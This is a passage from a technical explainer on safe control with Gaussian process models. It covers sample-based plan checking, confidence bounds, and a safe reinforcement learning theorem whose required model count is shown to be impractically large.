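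The number of waves limits the method to systems with few variables. The pendulum model has three inputs (angle, angular velocity and torque). A full grid with 21 frequencies per dimension has about 9,000 points in three dimensions and 38 billion in eight. Discarding the least important frequencies reduces the number of waves, but it still grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Checking a plan on sampled models

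A planner can draw several functions from the GP, simulate the plan with each one and accept it only if all the simulations are safe, instead of computing a tube. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), such a planner held a simulated pendulum upright within its constraints after training on 36 readings. The terminal controller came from 100 sampled models, and its feedback shrank deviations to 0.96 of their size at each step. This is slow enough that a persistent error of η per step could build up to 25η.

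A plan that is safe in every sampled model may still be unsafe on the real system. If a plan fixed before sampling is safe in five models drawn independently from the GP, then with 95% confidence it is unsafe in at most 45% of all models the GP could produce. If it is safe in 100 such models, the bound falls to 3%. Both bounds apply to random draws from the GP, but the real system is one fixed function that may not resemble any of those draws. A planner that uses the samples to choose its plan needs more of them to get the same bound.

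*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* closes this gap by drawing so many models that at least one is close to the truth. The system moves in episodes of T steps with Gaussian process noise. The true dynamics have d outputs, each with a norm of at most B relative to a known initial model. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of m models drawn from the prior is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, provided that

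m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

Here exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a draw from a zero-mean prior stays between −ζ and ζ everywhere. After each episode, the algorithm clips every sampled model to the current error band. If the band contains the true dynamics, clipping never moves a model farther from them, so a sampled model that was already close to them remains close.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The algorithm accepts a policy only if its expected total cost over an episode stays below the permitted limit in every sampled model, with a margin of

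ζ·√d·T²·C/σ_w,

where C is the highest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the process noise. The margin covers the difference between the true system and the close model. More noise makes it smaller, because noise blurs the trajectories and a slight change in the dynamics then matters less. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy in every episode meets the cost limit on the real system.

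The required number of models is enormous. Take d = 2, B = 3, k(x, x) = 1, δ = 0.01, T = 100, C = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, and suppose the initial policy leaves a reserve of 10 below the cost limit. The margin must fit within this reserve, so ζ must be below 0.00007. Even if a model had to be this close to the truth at only one input, the formula would require more than ten trillion models. The experiments used far fewer, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to their good results.

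The theorem also limits only the expected cost. Suppose each step in contact with an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 1 per episode. A policy can then spend all 100 steps of an episode in contact, as long as this happens in no more than one episode in a hundred. If a single collision destroys the drone, this guarantee is much weaker than keeping a tube clear of the obstacle.

In simulations with GP models, the algorithm met the cost limit in every episode while learning to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the mean prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks. Each result comes from five repetitions. In three repetitions on hardware, a remote-controlled race car running at 60 control steps per second learned to drive around an obstacle without exceeding its cost limit. The car's models were neural networks trained on earlier drives, and no error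 band with proven coverage was available for them.
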